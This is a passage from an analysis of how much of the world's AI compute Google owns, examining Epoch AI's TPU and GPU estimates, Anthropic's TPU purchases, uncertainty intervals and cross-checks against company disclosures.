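Epoch AI rounds this to 600,000 chips, with a capacity of 1.4 million H100e. Broadcom has also agreed to supply Anthropic with about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity*. The estimated number of chips depends heavily on the allowance for other equipment. heise online's *Anthropic wants over 3.5 gigawatts of computing capacity with Google's TPUs* assumes around 1,000 watts per chip and estimates 3.5 million TPUs. At 1,700 watts per chip, the total would be only 2.1 million, and lower still if the next generation needs more power, as heise online expects.

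The value of the orders is a rough check on the 600,000:

$21 billion ÷ 600,000 = $35,000 per chip

The $35,000 per chip is almost three times the $12,000 that Epoch AI estimates Google pays for a TPU module. At $12,000 per chip, Anthropic's $21 billion of orders would cover 1.75 million chips, more than all the TPUs Broadcom shipped in the first nine months of 2026. The orders must include much more than modules, which fits with Broadcom's sales of complete racks. But $35,000 is well above the $25,000 per chip in an earlier estimate for Anthropic's racks. At $25,000, the orders would cover 840,000 chips, which would need about 1.4 gigawatts, so some of the orders may be for delivery after 2026.

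Anthropic also may not own the whole gigawatt. Tom's Hardware describes it as part of an agreement with Google Cloud announced in October 2025. That agreement was for up to one million TPUs and more than a gigawatt, according to ITPro's *Anthropic pens multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom*. If Tan's gigawatt includes some of the chips that Anthropic rents, Anthropic's own purchases in 2026 could be closer to the 400,000 that SemiAnalysis reported than to 600,000. Epoch AI also notes that the chips appear to be for a data center that the company Fluidstack is developing with Anthropic, and that the data center's ownership structure is complicated.

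The TPUs that Google itself now sells are harder to separate out. Broadcom's sales to Anthropic are to a different customer, but Broadcom's revenue doesn't distinguish the TPUs that Google resells from those it keeps. Morgan Stanley's forecast of 0.3 gigawatts for the second half of 2026 would be about 180,000 TPU v7s.

### The effect on Google's total

Selling chips to outside buyers reduces Google's total compute but not the world's. The table shows the effect for the first nine months of 2026. Epoch AI's shipment estimates imply that suppliers delivered about 3.9 million H100e of TPUs in that time. If Google also bought 8% of Nvidia's chips, it added about 1.1 million H100e in GPUs. The world's stock was roughly 40 million H100e by the end of September, assuming the growth of recent years continued.

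| TPUs going to outside owners | TPUs Google added | All chips Google added | Google's total | Share of world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.9 million H100e | 5.0 million H100e | 10.0 million H100e | 25% |
| 10% | 3.5 million H100e | 4.6 million H100e | 9.6 million H100e | 24% |
| 20% | 3.1 million H100e | 4.2 million H100e | 9.2 million H100e | 23% |

For each 10% of TPU shipments that goes to other owners, Google's share of the world's compute falls by about one percentage point. For a single year, this effect is modest and smaller than the uncertainty in the TPU count.

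Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's share of the year's TPUs at 10–20% by comparing 600,000 chips with forecasts of more than 4 million, which gives about 15%. But judging by the first three quarters, shipments are more likely to be around 3 million. Anthropic's share would then be 20% if it bought 600,000 chips and 13% if it bought 400,000. Google's own sales would add about six percentage points if they match Morgan Stanley's forecast, so outside owners could receive about a quarter of the year's TPUs.

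Epoch AI counts every TPU as Google's through 2025 and has said it will revisit this for later quarters. Its ownership series ends before the first known deliveries to Anthropic, so the April estimate of 5 million H100e needs no correction for these sales. The shipment estimates run into 2026, but they count all TPUs regardless of the buyer. Adding them to the April figure without deducting the TPUs sold gives the top row of the table.

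Whether AI developers buy or rent their TPUs will affect Google's share of AI compute much more if demand grows as analysts expect. If OpenAI and Anthropic bought all 26 million TPUs that Kuo expects them to seek in 2028 and 2029, around four-fifths or more of the TPUs shipped in those years would belong to companies other than Google. If they rented those chips through Google Cloud instead, all of the chips would count as Google's.

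## How far the estimates could be wrong

Epoch AI's intervals for TPUs and Nvidia chips together give Google between 4.3 and 5.8 million H100e at the end of 2025. This range reflects uncertainty about the inputs, within limits that Epoch AI's researchers chose. If they set those limits too narrowly or left something out of the model, the real figure has more than the nominal 10% chance of being outside the range.

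### How the models produce an interval

The TPU model runs thousands of times, each time drawing values for Google's spending, Broadcom's margin and the cost of making each chip. It also draws a production mix and rescales the shares to add up to 100%. Since January 2026 the model has drawn prices from a log-normal distribution, in which a price 25% above the median is about as likely as one 20% below it. Epoch AI found that this change made little difference to the results.

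Epoch AI set the ranges around its estimates partly by judgment. For the GB200, for example, the evidence pointed to $35,000–40,000 per GPU, but Epoch AI widened the range to $33,000–42,000, a step it calls "somewhat unprincipled". It also warns readers not to take its intervals for Huawei's chips too literally.

In percentage terms, the interval for a total is narrower than the intervals for its parts, because some errors cancel out. In the last quarter of 2024, Epoch AI's interval for the TPU v6e runs from 32% below the median to 39% above it. Google was also receiving v5es and v5ps. Adding up the low ends for all three chips gives a total 34% below the sum of the medians, but all three are unlikely to be that low at once. If the three errors were independent, the interval for the total would run from about 22% below that sum to 26% above it.

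Errors in the production mix cancel out even more, since money that Google didn't spend on one TPU went to another. An error in Broadcom's margin doesn't cancel out, because if the margin was higher than Epoch AI thinks, every TPU cost more and Google bought fewer of each type in every quarter. The interval for all TPUs through 2025 still extends about 18% on each side of the estimate.

### Why intervals can overlap when the ranking is fairly certain

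The intervals for Google's and Meta's Nvidia chips overlap, although Meta probably has more. Epoch AI calculates both by multiplying each company's share by the same uncertain total.

Suppose Google bought 9% of Nvidia's chips and Meta bought 13%, and Nvidia's total is between 10 and 15 million H100e. Google would have 0.9 to 1.35 million and Meta 1.3 to 1.95 million. These ranges overlap slightly, but Meta would have 44% more than Google whatever the total is.

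The estimated shares could be wrong too. One of Epoch AI's cross-checks put Meta at about 11% of Nvidia's 2025 revenue, and subtracting the other cloud companies' shares from the 50% that Nvidia stated for the group could put Google at almost 11%. The ranking is therefore not beyond doubt, though it is more certain than the overlapping intervals suggest.

This kind of error cancels out less in the comparison between Google and Microsoft. Microsoft's compute is nearly all Nvidia chips, while most of Google's is TPUs, which Epoch AI estimates from Broadcom's revenue.

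### From the TPU interval to Google's share

Google has about 3.8 million H100e in TPUs and 1.2 million in GPUs, out of a world total of 20 million. The interval for TPUs runs from 3.1 million to 4.5 million, which puts Google's share between 22.3% and 27.5%. These shares adjust the world's total along with Google's, because both include the same TPUs, so the low end is 4.3 ÷ 19.3. If the total stayed at 20 million, the range would be wider, from 21.5% to 28.5%. The table compares the narrower range with the other main sources of error.

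| Input | Range | Google's share |
|---|---|---|
| Google's TPUs | 3.1 to 4.5 million H100e | 22.3% to 27.5% |
| Google's Nvidia chips, with Nvidia's total fixed | 0.96 to 1.59 million H100e | 23.8% to 27.0% |
| Nvidia's total sales | 10% higher to 10% lower | 24.0% to 26.1% |

If Nvidia sold more chips than estimated, Google's share would be lower, because about nine-tenths of the extra chips would have gone to other buyers. Treating the three errors as independent gives a combined range of about 22% to 28%. This is hardly wider than the range from the TPU count alone, because all three inputs are unlikely to have large errors that push the share in the same direction.

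### How large an error would cost Google first place

Microsoft, in second place, had just under 3.5 million H100e. Google had 1.2 million H100e in GPUs, so it would fall behind Microsoft if its TPUs came to less than about 2.3 million H100e. That is 40% below the estimate and well below the bottom of the interval.

An error in TPU prices could do this only if Google paid about 65% more per chip than Epoch AI estimates. The v6e would then cost about $6,800 instead of $4,100, and Broadcom's margin on it would be about 74%. Broadcom's statements in 2025 suggest a lower margin, and a semiconductor research firm put the price of the v6e at $4,000.

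The production mix alone could hardly account for a loss of 1.5 million H100e. Each billion dollars that Google spent on v5ps instead of v6es would reduce its capacity by about 150,000 H100e, so a loss that large would take $10 billion. That is more than the roughly $8.6 billion that Google spent on v6es in the first ten months of 2025.

Microsoft could also have more compute than estimated. If its total had a 90% interval of ±20%, and all the errors were independent and roughly normally distributed, the probability that Microsoft owned more than Google would be about 1%. This calculation assumes that the intervals are wide enough, which can be checked only where a company has published its own count.

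### Tests against companies' own counts

Three of Epoch AI's estimates can be compared with figures from the companies. The last two columns of the table apply the proportional error from each comparison to Google's TPUs.

| Chip | Epoch AI's estimate | Company's figure | TPU capacity with the same error | Google's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell, through October 2025 | 2.54 million | 3 million | 4.5 million H100e | 27.5% |
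| Nvidia Hopper, through October 2025 | 4.3 million | 4 million | 3.5 million H100e | 24% |
| Amazon Trainium2, through 2025 | 2.5 million | 1.4 million | 2.1 million H100e | 18% |

An error as large as the one for Trainium2 would put Google's total at about 3.3 million H100e, slightly below Microsoft's. Errors the size of the two Nvidia ones would leave Google well ahead.

The Nvidia tests are more relevant to TPUs, because Epoch AI counts both kinds of chip by dividing revenue by price. The two errors nearly cancel out in the number of chips, with 6.8 million estimated and 7 million disclosed, but they cancel out less in capacity. If each Blackwell is worth 2.5 H100e, the estimates come to about 10.7 million H100e, 7% less than the 11.5 million from the disclosed counts, possibly because Epoch AI assigned too much revenue to Hoppers and too little to Blackwells. The TPU count could be wrong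 in the same way, but Google and Broadcom disclose much less about the production mix than Nvidia does.

The close match between Epoch AI's Hopper estimate and Nvidia's disclosure is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI adjusted its model to fit the disclosure. In January 2026 it fixed a programming error that had made the model use higher Nvidia prices than intended. The corrected model gave more Hoppers than Nvidia had disclosed, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, and the total hardly changed.

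Jensen Huang also said that 4 million Hoppers had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI's breakdown assigns them about $126 billion, which at $25,000 each would give about 5 million chips, a quarter too many. Epoch AI could see the problem because Nvidia had published a count, but Google has published nothing that would reveal a similar mistake in the TPU estimates.

Trainium2 was a test of a different method. Epoch AI used satellite images and company statements to estimate that two large Amazon data centers had about 1 million of the chips. It then had to estimate how many were elsewhere. A version of the calculation in its methodology assumes that these sites had 70–85% of the Trainium2s used by Anthropic, and that Anthropic used 60–90% of all Trainium2s. With values near the middle of both ranges:

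1.03 million ÷ (0.775 × 0.75) = 1.8 million

The full model gives a median of 1.9 million and an interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million. Amazon's figure is near the bottom of that interval. But Epoch AI's original estimate was 2.5 million, and according to a note in its January data, the researchers were "relatively confident" that the total was above 2 million. If the estimate for the two sites was right, the sites had about 74% of all Trainium2s, much more than the 58% in the calculation above.

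Amazon's figure is also somewhat uncertain. The company said "over 1.4 million" in February 2026, five weeks after the end of the year, and its word "landed" could mean either delivered or running. Epoch AI suggests allowing for an error of about 10%, which is far too small to explain the difference.

An error as large as the one in the Trainium2 estimate is less likely for TPUs, because the TPU estimate does not depend on extrapolating from a few sites. But the Trainium2 case shows that researchers can be confident in an estimate that is 80% too high, even when they know a lot about the largest data centers involved.

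### What changed in the revisions

Epoch AI's January 2026 revision shows how much the TPU estimate depends on assumptions. After feedback from experts, Epoch AI assumed that v5e production ended by the end of 2024 and that the v6e was dominant from the first quarter of 2025. It also lowered the top of its range for Broadcom's margin from 70% to 65% for years after fiscal 2023. Estimated TPU capacity rose by 36%, the number of chips by 5% and their total cost by less than 3%.

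The lower margin can explain most of the increase in the number of chips. Moving the middle of the range from 60% to 57.5% lowers the price by about 6%, so the same money buys about 6% more chips. The faster switch to the v6e must therefore account for most of the increase in capacity.

If the older assumptions lowered the end-of-2025 estimate by the same proportion, Google would have had 2.8 million H100e in TPUs instead of 3.8 million. Its total would have been 4 million and its share 21%. The current 90% interval for TPUs starts at 3.1 million, so it excludes the 2.8 million implied by assumptions that Epoch AI used until late January 2026. The new assumptions may well be better, but the size of the change suggests that the interval is too narrow.

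The estimate of the five US hyperscalers' combined share of the world's compute rose from about two-thirds in an Epoch AI newsletter to 71% in a later analysis, mainly because of the correction for Oracle's double-counted chips. Epoch AI's announcement is dated April 6, nine days before the correction, but it already gives "over 70%", so Epoch AI probably updated the text afterward.

A lower figure in Epoch AI's methodology, around 60%, is the hyperscalers' share of Nvidia compute only. Their share of all AI compute is higher because they also own the TPUs and Trainium2s. Even so, the figures don't quite fit together:

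- 60% of Nvidia's 13 million: 7.8 million H100e
- TPUs: 3.8 million
- Trainium2s: 0.9 million
- total: 12.5 million, or 63% of the world's 20 million

Reaching 71% would take another 1.7 million H100e. AMD's chips can't account for that many, since it would be nearly two years of AMD's shipments at the late-2025 rate, and AMD had other customers. The 60% figure was probably rounded down or predates the correction.

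### Chips delivered but not running

The 25% is Google's share of the chips that suppliers have delivered. Its share of running chips could be quite different if Google installs its chips faster or more slowly than other owners do.

With a delay of one quarter, about 16 million H100e were running worldwide at the end of 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate, and Google had about 4 million of them. With a delay of two quarters, the figures were about 12 million worldwide and 2.7 million for Google. The table shows Google's share of running compute for each combination of delays.

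| | Others take one quarter | Others take two quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Google takes one quarter | 25% | 30% |
| Google takes two quarters | 18% | 22–23% |

The range is wider than the one from the TPU interval because deliveries were growing quickly. Google received about 1.3 million H100e in the third quarter of 2025, so a delay of one more quarter would leave many chips idle.

Evidence about the delays is limited. CoreWeave's presentations in early 2025 indicated about three months between buying GPUs and earning revenue from them, according to Epoch AI. On its earnings call for the fourth quarter of 2025, CoreWeave said it had installed more than 50,000 Blackwells within weeks of getting access to the data centers. The only evidence about Google is an industry analyst's claim that the company doesn't have enough TPUs to fill its data centers. If so, Google probably installs TPUs quickly,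 which makes the bottom row of the table less likely.

The estimates exclude Nvidia's unsold chips. Valuing Nvidia's inventory at selling prices suggests that these chips have a capacity of 0.9 million H100e, but the real figure may be higher because companies record inventory at production cost. According to Epoch AI, finished products made up $8.8 billion of the $21 billion inventory, and GPUs were perhaps 75% of those products. At a production cost of about $6,400 per B200, this would be about 1 million GPUs, or 2.5 million H100e. The capacity would be lower if many were older chips, and Reuters reported that Nvidia was holding about 700,000 H200s, probably for China. Counting 2.5 million H100e of unsold chips would lower Google's share to about 22%.

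### Retired and missing chips

Epoch AI doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired, although it thinks AI chips typically last three to six years. The omission makes little difference to Google's share so far. The Nvidia chips and TPUs that Epoch AI counts for 2022 and 2023 total about 1.6 million H100e, of which Google owned roughly 0.3 million. Even if all of them had been retired by the end of 2025, Google would have had 4.7 million of the remaining 18.4 million H100e, or 25.5%.

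The count also omits chips from smaller makers, such as Intel, Cerebras and Groq, and chips that Meta and Microsoft design. Epoch AI thinks these chips together probably provide less than 10% of the world's AI compute, though it says its research on most of the companies is limited. If they provided 10%, the world's total would be 22.2 million H100e and Google's share would be 22.5%. Unlike an error in the TPU count, this omission can only make the estimate of Google's share too high.

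### Private conversations and shared sources

Epoch AI's estimate of the production mix relies heavily on conversations with TPU experts and analysts. Outsiders can download the model and change the mix, but they can't check what the experts said or how they knew it. The experts may also have relied on the same industry reports, in which case their agreement would add little evidence.

Epoch AI relies on SemiAnalysis reports for the timing of TPU production, Nvidia's server prices, the hyperscalers' discount, Huawei's output and the timing of Amazon's deliveries. If SemiAnalysis tends to overestimate how quickly new chips reach full production, several of these inputs could be wrong in the same direction. A Monte Carlo model that draws them independently would then produce an interval that is too narrow.

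### Checks from outside the chip market

Google's disclosed electricity use could provide a check that doesn't depend on Broadcom's revenue or chip prices. It covers far more of Google's AI hardware than any list of individual sites, but it also covers the ordinary servers behind products such as Search and YouTube.

Multiplying Epoch AI's TPU counts by each chip's rated power gives about 2.2 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Google's GPUs would add roughly 0.7 gigawatts. With cooling and other equipment, the total would be about 6 gigawatts if every chip were installed and running at full power. Moving the TPU count to either end of its interval would change that total by about 0.8 gigawatts. To detect an error of that size, an outsider would need to know how much power Google's ordinary servers use, how many AI chips are running and how busy they are. An annual figure is also a poor match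 for a year-end count, because Google's AI compute nearly quadrupled during 2025.

SemiAnalysis reported in 2024 that Google had millions of TPUs in data centers drawing more than 1 gigawatt. Epoch AI's current data give about 2.1 million TPUs by the middle of that year, with a rated power of 0.59 gigawatts. Doubling that power to account for cooling and other equipment gives about 1.2 gigawatts, which agrees with the report. But this rough check doesn't cover most of the TPU capacity Google owned at the end of 2025, which arrived later, and Epoch AI's model isn't fully independent of SemiAnalysis.

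Records of individual data centers cover much less of Google's compute. The largest AI data center Epoch AI had identified as of August 2024 was Google's site in Papillion, Nebraska, with 80,000 H100e. By Epoch AI's current counts, that was roughly a tenth of what Google owned at the time and less than 2% of what it owned at the end of 2025.

Estimates are uncertain even for sites that researchers have found. Epoch AI generally gives its data-center figures an 80% interval of a factor of 1.5 in either direction. For a site estimated at 100,000 H100e, the interval would be 67,000 to 150,000, which is proportionally much wider than the 90% interval for all of Google's TPUs. Adding up many sites would reduce the random errors, but researchers would still have to estimate how much of Google's compute is at sites they haven't found. A similar estimate for Trainium2 was wrong, even though the known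 sites had most of the chips.

Supercomputer datasets are also incomplete. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) introduced a dataset of large AI systems that is now part of Epoch AI's data collection. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology news site, Epoch AI states in its documentation that its cluster data covers 10–20% of the world's total performance. Coverage of Google could be higher or lower, but at the same rate the dataset would include 0.5 to 1 million of Google's 5 million H100e. Scaling up from 0.75 million H100e of known systems would give 7.5 million at 10% coverage and 3.75 million at 20%, a range too wide to show whether Google has 4 or 6 million.

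Customs records are better suited to checking the world's total than Google's share. Epoch AI's import database could reveal a large error in the estimated number of chips sold worldwide, but it would not distinguish a chip that Google installed in the United States from one that Microsoft installed there.
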